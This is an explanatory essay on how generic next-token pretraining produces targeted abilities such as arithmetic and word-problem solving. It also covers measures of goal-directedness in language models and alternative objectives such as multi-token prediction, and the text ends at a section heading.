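# How generic pretraining objectives produce targeted capabilities in language models

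## Next-token prediction and what counts as a targeted ability

A language model is a computer program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts a very large body of text well. This first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, has the generic objective of predicting what comes next. Although the objective is not specific to translation, arithmetic or programming, the resulting models can do all three to some degree. Researchers can explain a good part of how that happens, but it is less settled how far developers can choose the abilities in advance.

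### Tokens and the loss

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. OpenAI's GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). Next-token prediction means training a model to give high probability to the token that comes next in a text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the next token. A passage of five tokens yields four predictions to score: the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on.

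The score is the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token:

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of predictions, and the loss is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2. A correct token that had probability 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, one that had probability 0.01 gives about 6.6 bits, and one that had probability 1 gives zero. After each batch of text, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Training therefore favors computing whatever helps predict the next token at each position, although *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) shows that tokens further ahead also shape what a model computes at earlier positions.

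### What one subtraction is worth

In the sentence "12 apples, minus 5, leaves 7", only the last token depends on subtraction. Predicting the others takes no arithmetic, since a plural noun is likely after "12" and a number is likely after "minus". Suppose a model that cannot subtract has learned that a small number is likely at the end, and gives 7 a probability of 0.25. Its loss on that token is −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits. A model that can subtract gives 7 a probability close to 1, so its loss there is almost zero. If one token in 10,000 is of this kind, learning to subtract lowers the average loss by about 2/10,000, or 0.0002 bits per token.

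Such a change would be too small to notice in the loss during training. Training still pushes the weights toward it, because the algorithm adds up a separate contribution from every position. The push to raise the score of the correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The value of 1 − p is 0.75 for the 7 and close to zero for tokens the model already predicts well. Training also covers a great many positions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. If one token in 10,000 were like the 7, that corpus would contain 590 million of them.

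The same reasoning applies to any skill that makes some token easier to predict. Jason Wei, a researcher at OpenAI when he wrote *Some intuitions about large language models*, calls next-word prediction "massively multi-task learning" and gives an example sentence for each task: one about the capital of Denmark for factual knowledge, a film review for sentiment, and a first-grade exam with "3 + 8 + 4 =" for arithmetic. Wei treats the overall loss as a weighted sum of the losses on all these tasks. In a later lecture, *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, he gives mathematical ability an illustrative weight of 0.0001 in overall accuracy, the same one in 10,000, and grammar a weight of 0.002. This is a simplification, since predicting a single token can require several skills at once, but it shows why training on a generic loss weakly pushes a model towards very many specific abilities.

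The training signal for reasoning might be too weak to produce it. Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimates that errors of reasoning, such as a character who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, account for less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. The essay then considers how learning from so weak a signal could fail. It might take more text than exists, or a model might keep absorbing surface facts and never learn the underlying reasoning. A network could also memorize "12 minus 5 is 7" as a fact, and for a few thousand sums a table needs less capacity than a procedure. Gwern answers that the table grows with every new sum (there are a million pairs of numbers below 1,000), so with enough varied data the accurate predictor that needs the least capacity is one that does the arithmetic. This is a plausible argument about what training favours, but experiments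 are needed to show whether it happens in a given model.

### From GPT-2's hypothesis to GPT-3's arithmetic

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 as a model trained "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of web text. Radford and colleagues had reason to expect more from it than fluent prose, because plain text can state a task. For instance, a translation exercise can be written as the words "translate to French", followed by an English text and its French translation. Ordinary supervised training would score a model only on the French text. Next-token prediction scores it on every token, including the French ones, so a model that predicted every token as well as possible would also translate as well as possible. Radford and colleagues therefore speculated that a large enough model would begin to learn the tasks that people demonstrate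 in ordinary writing, because doing so improves prediction.

The argument applies to a perfect predictor, which no real model is. In preliminary experiments with text laid out as explicit tasks, learning was "much slower" than under direct supervision, and even the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, still underfitted its training text. Its results on specific tasks look like early progress. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 for overlap with reference answers, compared with 89 for people, without training on any of the 127,000 examples provided. It translated French into English at 11.5 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, even though its developers had removed non-English pages from the training text. The best system that learned without paired texts scored 33.5. GPT-2 correctly answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions,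 and its summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article.

A year later, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept the same objective and trained GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger, with 175 billion parameters. They tested it without updating its weights, using prompts that contained only an instruction ("zero-shot"), one worked example ("one-shot"), or typically 10 to 100 examples ("few-shot"). With few-shot prompts, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition and 98.9% of two-digit subtractions right, while the next smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, got about half right.

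Memorization explains little of this. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found 2 of 2,000 subtractions and 17 of 2,000 additions. The search covered only fixed ways of writing a problem, so it would have missed one set out in a table. But the wrong answers also looked like failed calculation, since GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1. Accuracy fell to about 25% with four-digit numbers and about 10% with five-digit numbers. So pretraining had produced something closer to an unreliable procedure than to a stored list of answers.

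### Grade-school word problems

Doing bare sums is a narrow skill, and most people who want arithmetic from a language model want it applied to a situation described in words. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced a standard test of this, GSM8K, which has 8,500 grade-school problems, 1,000 of them for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The written solution is 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each. The 8, the 96 and the 6 are all results of calculations, like the 7 in the sentence about apples, but here the model must first work out which operation the story calls for.

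GSM8K is an easy test by 2026 standards. This is part of why it is useful, since its results range from models that failed most of the problems to base models that score above 90%. Answers are also easy to check, because a program can compare the final number with the answer key. The check is imperfect, since flawed reasoning sometimes produces the right number.

Cobbe and colleagues further trained GPT-3 models on the 7,500 remaining problems, using the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. A 6-billion-parameter model then solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its steps, and 5.2% when it had been trained to give only the final answer. Extrapolating "naively" from the trend across model sizes, they estimated that reaching 80% would take 10¹⁶ parameters. Four years later, the 32-billion-parameter model of Ettinger and colleagues scored 80.6% before any post-training, with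 roughly 300,000 times fewer parameters than the estimate. The extrapolation had varied model size but not the training text, which developers were changing a great deal by 2025.

### The stages of training

Olmo 3 is a convenient case because its developers published the data and intermediate models for every stage. The models were first pretrained on web pages, academic papers and code. Mid-training followed, which keeps the next-token objective but narrows the data towards chosen abilities. This stage used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total, and combined the best of the earlier text with large amounts of mathematics and code problems, question-and-answer material, instructions and worked reasoning. During mid-training, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on three mathematics tests, including GSM8K, rose from 23.5 to 59.8. A short further stage trained the models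 to handle long documents and lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average by about five points.

A base model is a model that has gone through pretraining and any mid-training, but not post-training. The word "base" can mislead. Olmo 3's base model learned to solve word problems by predicting text, but its developers had chosen some of that text for this purpose, so its 80.6% score is poor evidence of what undirected web text would have taught it.

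Post-training covers all the training that comes afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example inputs paired with the outputs they want, as Cobbe and colleagues did with their 7,500 problems. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes an attempt more likely when an automatic check finds it correct. Ettinger and colleagues added a stage between these two that trains the model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. The larger base model scored 43.8 on MATH, a harder set of problems than GSM8K. After all three stages, the version that writes out long reasoning before it answers scored 96.2. The two scores come from different test suites, so the difference between them is only a rough measure of improvement. Even an exact measure would not show how much of the ability post-training created and how much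 was already in the base model but hard to bring out.

### What makes an ability targeted

"Good at maths" is too vague to settle that, or to let a developer judge whether training worked. A targeted ability is the capability to reach a stated score on a stated task, which someone can call up on request and leave out when it is unwanted. In the running example, the target might be to solve at least 80% of the GSM8K test problems in one attempt each, with written steps, whenever a user asks for a solution. The choice of test matters because the Olmo 3 model that scored 80.6% on GSM8K scored 61.2% on GSM Symbolic, which rebuilds problems of the same kind from templates with different names and numbers. A developer who had promised "grade-school word problems" could cite either figure. Directedness is how strongly a process pushes outcomes towards a stated target relative to a stated default,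 so it is also undefined until someone has written the target down.

Discussions of what a model "can do" often confuse whether the model has an ability, whether it shows that ability by default, and whether anyone can control the ability. These questions can have different answers for the same model and task.

Whether a tester finds an ability depends partly on how thoroughly they test for it. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 words with a stray character between every two letters and asked for the original word. GPT-3 recovered about 8% of the words when given only an instruction, and about 67% when the prompt also included 100 examples. A tester who used only the instruction would have recorded the ability as nearly absent. Researchers dispute whether the examples taught GPT-3 the task or only showed it which task was wanted. A low score under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a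 model lacks an ability, while a high score on problems that are new to the model is good evidence that it has the ability.

A model can also have an ability that it does not use. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) studied how three models handled stories and problems under standard prompts. An exploratory addition after the main study used 90 direct requests for "non-causal" solutions, roughly ones that do not work through cause and effect. The models complied in 80 to 87% of those trials, which shows that they could produce such content, but the sample is too small to show much about how reliably they do so.

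Default behaviour needs a different kind of measurement from ability. In the usual statistical model of a test, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is ability, b is the difficulty of the item and a is how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) models propensities, such as a leaning towards risk, with an upper limit as well as a lower one, so that success is likely only between the two. The usual model is the special case in which the upper limit has no effect. Working out sums unprompted is plausibly a propensity, since a model that never does it is a poor shopping assistant, but one that always does it will solve a word problem that the user only wanted translated into Spanish.

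Control means being able to change that behaviour at will. GPT-2 already allowed a little control. Radford and colleagues obtained summaries by adding "TL;DR:" after an article, and the score dropped by 6.4 points when they left the phrase out. Getting a model to hold back an ability can be harder, and benchmark accuracy doesn't measure whether it does. A tutoring company may want a model that can solve the cookie problem to check a pupil's working, but gives a hint when the pupil asks for the answer. That model could get the same score on a standard GSM8K test as one that always tells the pupil the answer is 6.

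## Defining and measuring directedness

A claim that a language model "is aimed at" word problems could be about the training process, the finished model or the user's control over it. Training pushes the weights towards a low loss. The finished model may behave as though it were pursuing some goal, and a user's request may or may not change what it does. Strong directedness in one of these is weak evidence of it in the others. For example, pretraining pushes very hard towards predicting text well, but the finished model does not necessarily act to make text more predictable. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses the same gap in reinforcement learning. A model trained to earn a reward will not necessarily go on seeking that reward after training. No theory yet predicts from an agent's training what the agent will in effect pursue, so researchers have to measure it.

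### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a simple measure in his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires a ranking of all possible outcomes from best to worst. One counts the outcomes at least as good as the one reached, divides by the number of all outcomes, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm:

OP = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good / all outcomes)

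*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 essay that reviews several such proposals, gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the score is −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0.

The score depends on the ranking. Suppose a pupil asks about Beth's cookies, and a model could send any of eight replies. A parent who wants the answer might rank a full solution first and a bare "6" second, so the "6" scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. A tutoring company that wants pupils to do their own working might rank the "6" last. All eight replies, counting the "6" itself, are then at least as good as the "6", so it scores −log₂(8/8) = 0 bits.

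Any outcome can look directed if the ranking is chosen after the event. For example, any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if someone ranks that exact sequence first. To address this problem, Yudkowsky proposed treating something as an optimizer only if stating its goal and its power shortens the total description of what happens. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" is already a complete description, and adding that the coin "wants" heads only makes it longer.

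Counting outcomes also treats them all as equally likely, so the result depends on how someone divides them up. If "6" and "6." count as separate, equally good replies, there are nine outcomes, three of them at least as good, and the parent's score drops from 2 bits to about 1.6. Counting fails when there are infinitely many outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nobody acts or if someone takes a default action. A score of 2 bits then means that an outcome at least as good had a one-in-four chance under the default distribution.

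For training, a natural default is the same model without the intervention in question. For example, the smaller Olmo 3 model averaged 23.5% on mathematics before mid-training. If it solved a particular problem at that rate, a correct answer after mid-training would count as −log₂ 0.235, or about 2.1 bits. With random characters as the default, the same answer would count as far more bits, but most of them would be due to pretraining.

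Some readers of the two essays disliked this dependence on a default. One objected that an observer who knows everything about an optimizer would find its success unsurprising, and so would never score it as optimizing. Another argued that choosing the default is "the entire problem, basically". I think the objection is weaker for training experiments, where developers can often build the default model and test it.

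A ranking also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Intuitively, reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more when it is nearly as good as the best. A utility function captures these differences by giving every outcome a number, but utilities have no natural zero or unit, so doubling them all or adding a constant to each should not change a good measure. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers measuring each utility from the worst outcome, but adding a terrible outcome that never happens can then make the score arbitrarily low. The essay ends without a measure that meets all its requirements.

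### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Optimization power measures results, which can be due to luck. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) scored behaviour instead. They followed the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or right and moves towards the cheese or away from it. The utility function U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

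The calculation starts by supposing that the mouse pursues U with some degree of success. For each possible degree of success, there is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. The next step is to pick whichever of these policies best predicts the mouse's real behaviour, and to subtract how well a uniformly random guess predicts it:

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

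π is the real policy, and E_π is the average over its behaviour. The maximum is over the "as random as possible" policies π*, and the sum is over decisions D. Pa_D is the information available at decision D, and n_D is the number of possible actions there.

Suppose that the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. With one decision, each π* gives an action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β = 0 means random choice and a large β means almost perfect choice. The best fit has e^β/(e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, so β = ln 2. The score in bits is then:

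0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5 ≈ −0.72 + 1 = 0.28

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they get the same quantity as 0.19 nats. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0. Under optimization power, however, the random mouse averages 0.5 bits, because half the time it reaches an outcome with a default probability of one half, which is worth 1 bit.

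A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28, because its aversion makes it just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for any system that does worse than chance. They also prove that rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, which solves the problem with the simpler proposals, and that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect.

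Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of directedness. In a small grid world with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy's directedness at each size. The score for the official goal fell because more policies could now do well at it. But the score stayed high when the algorithm could search for the best-fitting utility function, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed towards those.

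The score also depends on how the choices are described. If a model answers a sum correctly 80% of the time and the only options are "right" and "wrong", it scores 0.28 bits, the same as the mouse. If the options are 100 possible numbers, the same accuracy scores about 4.6 bits, because a random guess would succeed only once in 100 tries. Scores from the two set-ups are not comparable, so a developer who reports a score also has to report the list of options.

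### How much of its ability a model uses

A low score on either measure could mean that a model lacks an ability or that it leaves the ability unused. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They compared a model's performance with the performance it could have reached by making full use of its capabilities:

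GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score from random actions, and R_c is the best average score possible at the model's level of ability. A result of 1 means the model fully uses its ability, and 0 means it does no better than random. A weak model can therefore get a result of 1 on a task it does badly, if it does as well as its ability allows.

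R_c is not directly observable, so the method estimates it from performance on subtasks. Suppose a model gets single sums right 98% of the time and, when asked only which operations a story problem calls for, is right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, a model that fully used both skills would solve 0.9 × 0.98³, or about 85%, of story problems with three sums. If the model actually solves 60%, and random answers are almost never correct, its goal-directedness is about 0.71.

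Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in a text-based world of three to five blocks:

- In Information Gathering, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block was noisy, so a careful model would measure repeatedly.
- In Cognitive Effort, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible.
- Plan and Execute added the building work. The environment replaced 20% of actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
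- The Combined task was the same, except that the model had to measure the blocks first.

To estimate R_c for Information Gathering, they had each model estimate the height of a single block as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

In tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one once and built a poor tower. GPT-4o could build a requested tower almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but it did no better than the other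 models when building was the last step of a plan.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a fairly stable property of a model. Prompts could change a model's score slightly. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its estimated ability.

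The estimate of R_c could be wrong. If a model measures well but does not see how measuring fits into the larger task, its planning problem would be mistaken for low directedness under the formula. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right approach, although on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. Developers may also have trained the models to be brief, which works against careful measurement. The models are far less capable than those of late 2026, so the method is now of more interest than the scores.

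### Evidence from inside the model

A model that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not be heading for the exit, or it may be heading for the exit but have the wrong location for it. To tell these cases apart, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with a study of activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text.

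Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, a full text view of grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and asked it to walk to a goal one move at a time. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model were responding to the task and not to familiar layouts. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. But it also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves on those grids were towards the key. The researchers suspect the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

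They then trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, to reconstruct the grid. The better probe labelled around 70% of squares correctly, and on average it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, about 58% were optimal on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate map of the grid rather than a lack of direction. Some of the agreement is probably luck, though, since two of the four moves are often equally good and a slightly wrong map will make some errors look optimal. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one.

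Another probe predicted the model's next move with 41.5% accuracy from activations just before its written reasoning and 66.5% from activations just after, compared with 25% for guessing. The probe recovered a sequence of five moves 7.3% of the time at best, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting what the model does. To test whether the model used the information, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where they had moved the model or the goal. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced every layer at once, at particular tokens. Replacing a single layer at the kind of position the probes had used had no effect. The study is therefore good evidence that the model represents the goal's rough location, but weak evidence that it uses those representations to choose its moves.

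Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for directedness in activations without specifying a goal. They compare two ways of producing a policy, such as drawing a random goal and finding a near-optimal policy for it, or drawing a random policy. They count a policy as goal-directed if the first method is much more likely to produce it. They also treat policies for sparse goals, which reward only a few situations, as more goal-directed because these goals require more foresight.

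For language models, the researchers used a loose analogy. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, on GSM8K, computing the loss on either one random token per text or every token. They then trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart from their activations, and it also worked on models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems. The analogy counts training on every token as less goal-directed, so ordinary next-token prediction falls at that end of the scale by construction. The experiment shows that the choice of loss makes a detectable difference to a model's activations, but I don't think it shows that this difference is goal-directedness.

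### The observer's part in the measurement

Each of these measures requires someone to choose a goal, a default or a list of options. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness therefore cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

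Much of their argument depends on how finely a goal is described. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behaviour in one maze is consistent with all three. If every path leads into a black hole, wandering at random is an optimal way to reach it, so whether the mouse counts as directed towards the black hole depends on the formal set-up. When two mice react to each other, the calculations quickly become intractable.

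Rajcic and Søgaard argue that probes are not enough to establish a model's goals, because very different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and their probes did no better than chance at identifying from the weights which task a network had learned. This result is less of a problem for Arghal and colleagues, who read the activations of a single model on a known task, than for anyone who hopes to build a general detector of goals.

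*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that agency depends on the chosen frame of reference, since even the boundary between a system and its environment is open to choice. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system. It looks for agency in how a system processes information instead.

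The measures can still be useful despite this objection if their users claim less for them. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, yet people who agree on the frame will agree on the speed. Testers who write down the same target, default and options should likewise get the same score, within sampling error, and critics can see which choice to dispute. Calling a system directed also has to help predict its behaviour. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that anything counts as an agent if its supposed utility is the same for every outcome, since every action is then equally good. That description fits any behaviour, so it predicts nothing. They therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour changes when the conditions around it change. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful,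 as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

This reply does not show that a model has one true goal. On GSM8K, a model that scores high on "gives the correct answer" also scores high on "gives the answer in the key". We can tell the two apart only on problems where they differ, such as those where the key is wrong.

### Measuring a model trained only to predict text

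Suppose a developer wants to know whether a base model is directed at word problems. Optimization power measures how far training moved the model's results from a default. To tell whether the objective or the choice of text was responsible, the developer needs the default to be a model trained with the same objective on different text.

Everitt and colleagues' measure is harder to apply because it relies on the prompt giving the model a goal. The eight models they tested had all been post-trained, which teaches a model to treat a request as a task. A base model that can do the sums but fails the word problem may be leaving ability unused, or it may be continuing the text as something other than an exercise. The measure also requires a good estimate of what the base model can do, which researchers get by sampling many answers, looking for the shortest program that reaches a given score, or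 testing small random changes to the weights. Probes could show that a base model represents the numbers in the word problem, but as with GPT-OSS-20B, that would not show that it uses them to reach an answer.

MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic system is maximally directed towards its own actions if the utility function can be chosen freely. Measuring a language model's maximum entropy goal-directedness towards the text it produces therefore reveals very little. The target must instead be a result of that text, such as whether the final number matches the answer key. The score still depends on the prompt as well as the model. A good predictor of text should complete a textbook's worked example with the right answer and a struggling pupil's homework with a plausible mistake, so the same model could be strongly directed towards correct answers after one prompt and hardly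 at all after another.

The formula can also measure a user's control if the target includes the request. Steerability tests examine this kind of control more broadly. If pupils ask for the answer half the time and for a hint the other half, a model that always gives the answer scores 1 bit for the target "give the answer" but 0 bits for "do what the pupil asked", because it complies no more often than chance. A model that complied with 80% of both kinds of request would score 0.28 bits for the second target, the same as the mouse.

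## Choosing the pretraining objective

A developer who wants a model to solve word problems must first decide what pretraining will score. Next-token prediction is the usual choice. Alternatives include predicting hidden words, predicting several tokens ahead, scoring the model's internal state, changing how much each token counts, and rewarding correct answers instead of predicting text. None of these is specific to arithmetic, but they push a model towards different computations.

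### How scoring one token builds features for later ones

When a model reads "Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies", all it has to predict at "dozen" is "cookies". Knowing that 4 × 2 = 8 is no help there, although it will help when the solution begins. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* explains why next-token training can still produce such early calculations. It traces the gradient, the signal that determines how training changes each weight, and finds that it can shape the activations at one position by three routes:

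- In direct learning, the signal comes from the prediction of the very next token, here "cookies".
- In pre-caching, it comes from later predictions that use the activations at this position. If computing 8 at "dozen" makes the solution easier to predict, training strengthens that computation.
- In circuit sharing, it comes from predictions that don't use this position's activations at all. The network applies the same weights everywhere, so a circuit that training built for other positions also runs at "dozen".

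The researchers tested this by switching routes off in small models. In one toy task, the first half of a sequence is random, and the second half repeats whichever tokens most often followed an "A". Noticing that the previous token was an "A" doesn't help a model predict the random half, but the model needs this information to predict the second half. Models without pre-caching or circuit sharing represented this feature worst, and no model without pre-caching learned the task.

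Probes can partly reconstruct the board from the activations of a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, but they do worse on squares that don't affect the next legal moves. For those squares, the direct signal was indistinguishable from zero, while the other two routes still pushed the model to represent them.

On simple children's stories, tiny models without pre-caching, which means computing information early for use in predicting later tokens, had a final loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary models. Both kinds of model represented grammar about equally well, so pre-caching seems to matter for something beyond syntax. In Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, features with unusually large effects on later tokens were often about code or formal structure, but they were less useful than other features for predicting tokens up to five places further ahead.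 Much of what looks like planning may therefore be a by-product of next-token prediction, because information that helps predict the next token often helps with later ones too.

### When the training text gives the plan away

Pre-caching needs later tokens that are hard to predict without the early computation. Ordinary training uses teacher forcing, which means the model always receives the true text so far, including the earlier part of the answer. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) showed that teacher forcing can remove the need to plan.

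The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph. Suppose two arms leave node 3, one running 3, 8, 5, 1 and the other 3, 6, 9, 4. The model receives the links in shuffled order, along with the start (3) and the goal (4), and has to write 3, 6, 9, 4. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, since only 9 leads to 4, only 6 leads to 9, and only 3 leads to 6.

In training, however, the model already has the 6 when it predicts the 9, so it only needs to look up the link that starts at 6, and it can get the 4 from the 9 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. Once the model has learned the lookup, the tokens after the 6 provide almost no further signal. Only the 6 depends on the full backward search, and a search with one wrong step does no better than a guess,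 so training has no partial success to build on. If each of four steps could be any of ten operations, training would have to find one combination among 10⁴.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small Transformer (the standard design for language models), the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different design, on 200,000 of these graphs. The models fit the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs they did no better than choosing an arm at random, which is right half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that node's arm to its end.

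A more familiar criticism of next-token prediction is that small errors add up. With a 1% chance of error per token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%. Checking and backtracking could repair some of those errors because the predictor is still accurate, whereas in the star-graph task, training never produced an accurate predictor.

Writing the path backwards (4, 9, 6, 3) makes every step a lookup, and even models trained from scratch could then solve the task. Earlier researchers had also reversed the answer in addition, where the leading digit can depend on carries from the right. A worked solution to a word problem similarly splits the calculation into easier steps. Once "4 × 2 = 8" is in the text, "8 × 12 = 96" takes one multiplication. An answer key that gives only the final "6" is more like the star graph with its path written forwards, because predicting one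 token takes the whole calculation. Consistent with this, Cobbe and colleagues found that their model did much better when it wrote out its steps.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected, but didn't test, that the same failure would affect harder tasks such as writing stories. Frydenlund (2025) disputes this in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. Standard training failed again, even on graphs of nine nodes, but small changes made the task learnable with next-token prediction. One change was to hide some of the answer tokens in the input. With the 6 hidden, the model can predict the 9 by finding the node that leads to 4, which is the first step of the backward search. It can then learn the search in stages. On this account, the star graph is hard because it is so minimal that it has no easier parts to learn first.

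Hiding tokens worked less well on larger graphs, and none of the graphs had more than five arms. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) also kept teacher forcing, and solved star graphs by inserting a later part of the path into the training text as a subgoal. Both results suggest that developers can sometimes fix an apparent fault in the objective by changing the training text.

### Masked and multi-token prediction

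Masked prediction hides some of the tokens in a text and trains the model to predict them from the words on both sides. Google's BERT (2018) is the best-known example. If the 5 is missing from "12 apples, minus 5, leaves 7", the model can work it out from the 12 and the 7. Next-token prediction doesn't train that calculation on this sentence, because the model has to predict the 5 before it sees the 7. Frydenlund notes that a masked-prediction model had already solved small star graphs. However, each pass scores only the hidden tokens, which are a small share of the text, and the model gets no direct practice in writing from left to right.

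Multi-token prediction keeps the left-to-right order but looks further ahead. The network has k outputs, and output m predicts the token m places on:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

T is the number of positions, m runs from 1 to k, and k = 1 gives ordinary next-token prediction. In the star graph, the second output must predict the 9 before the 6 appears, so the lookup does not help.

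*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16-million-parameter models on graphs with two arms. Given 500,000 examples, models trained to predict two tokens at once reached 100% accuracy, while models trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50%. Multi-token prediction also did better in most settings on trees that branch at every step, where the cheat is impossible, so blocking the cheat is only part of the explanation. The paper's analysis of a two-layer model suggests that the extra output also gives the first layer its own signal to find the goal, so the second layer only has to find the node that leads there. The model uses only the first output to write its answer, so the benefit comes entirely from training.

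The gains varied widely by task. In Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 64.9% with seven tokens and hardly at all with two. In 3-SAT, where the solver finds true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5%.

Developers of large models, including DeepSeek-V3, have adopted the method. According to *MemoSight* (2026), its benefits appear mainly in large-scale pretraining, so adding it during fine-tuning may achieve little. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several objectives of this type made models clearly worse at predicting the next token.

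### Predicting an internal representation

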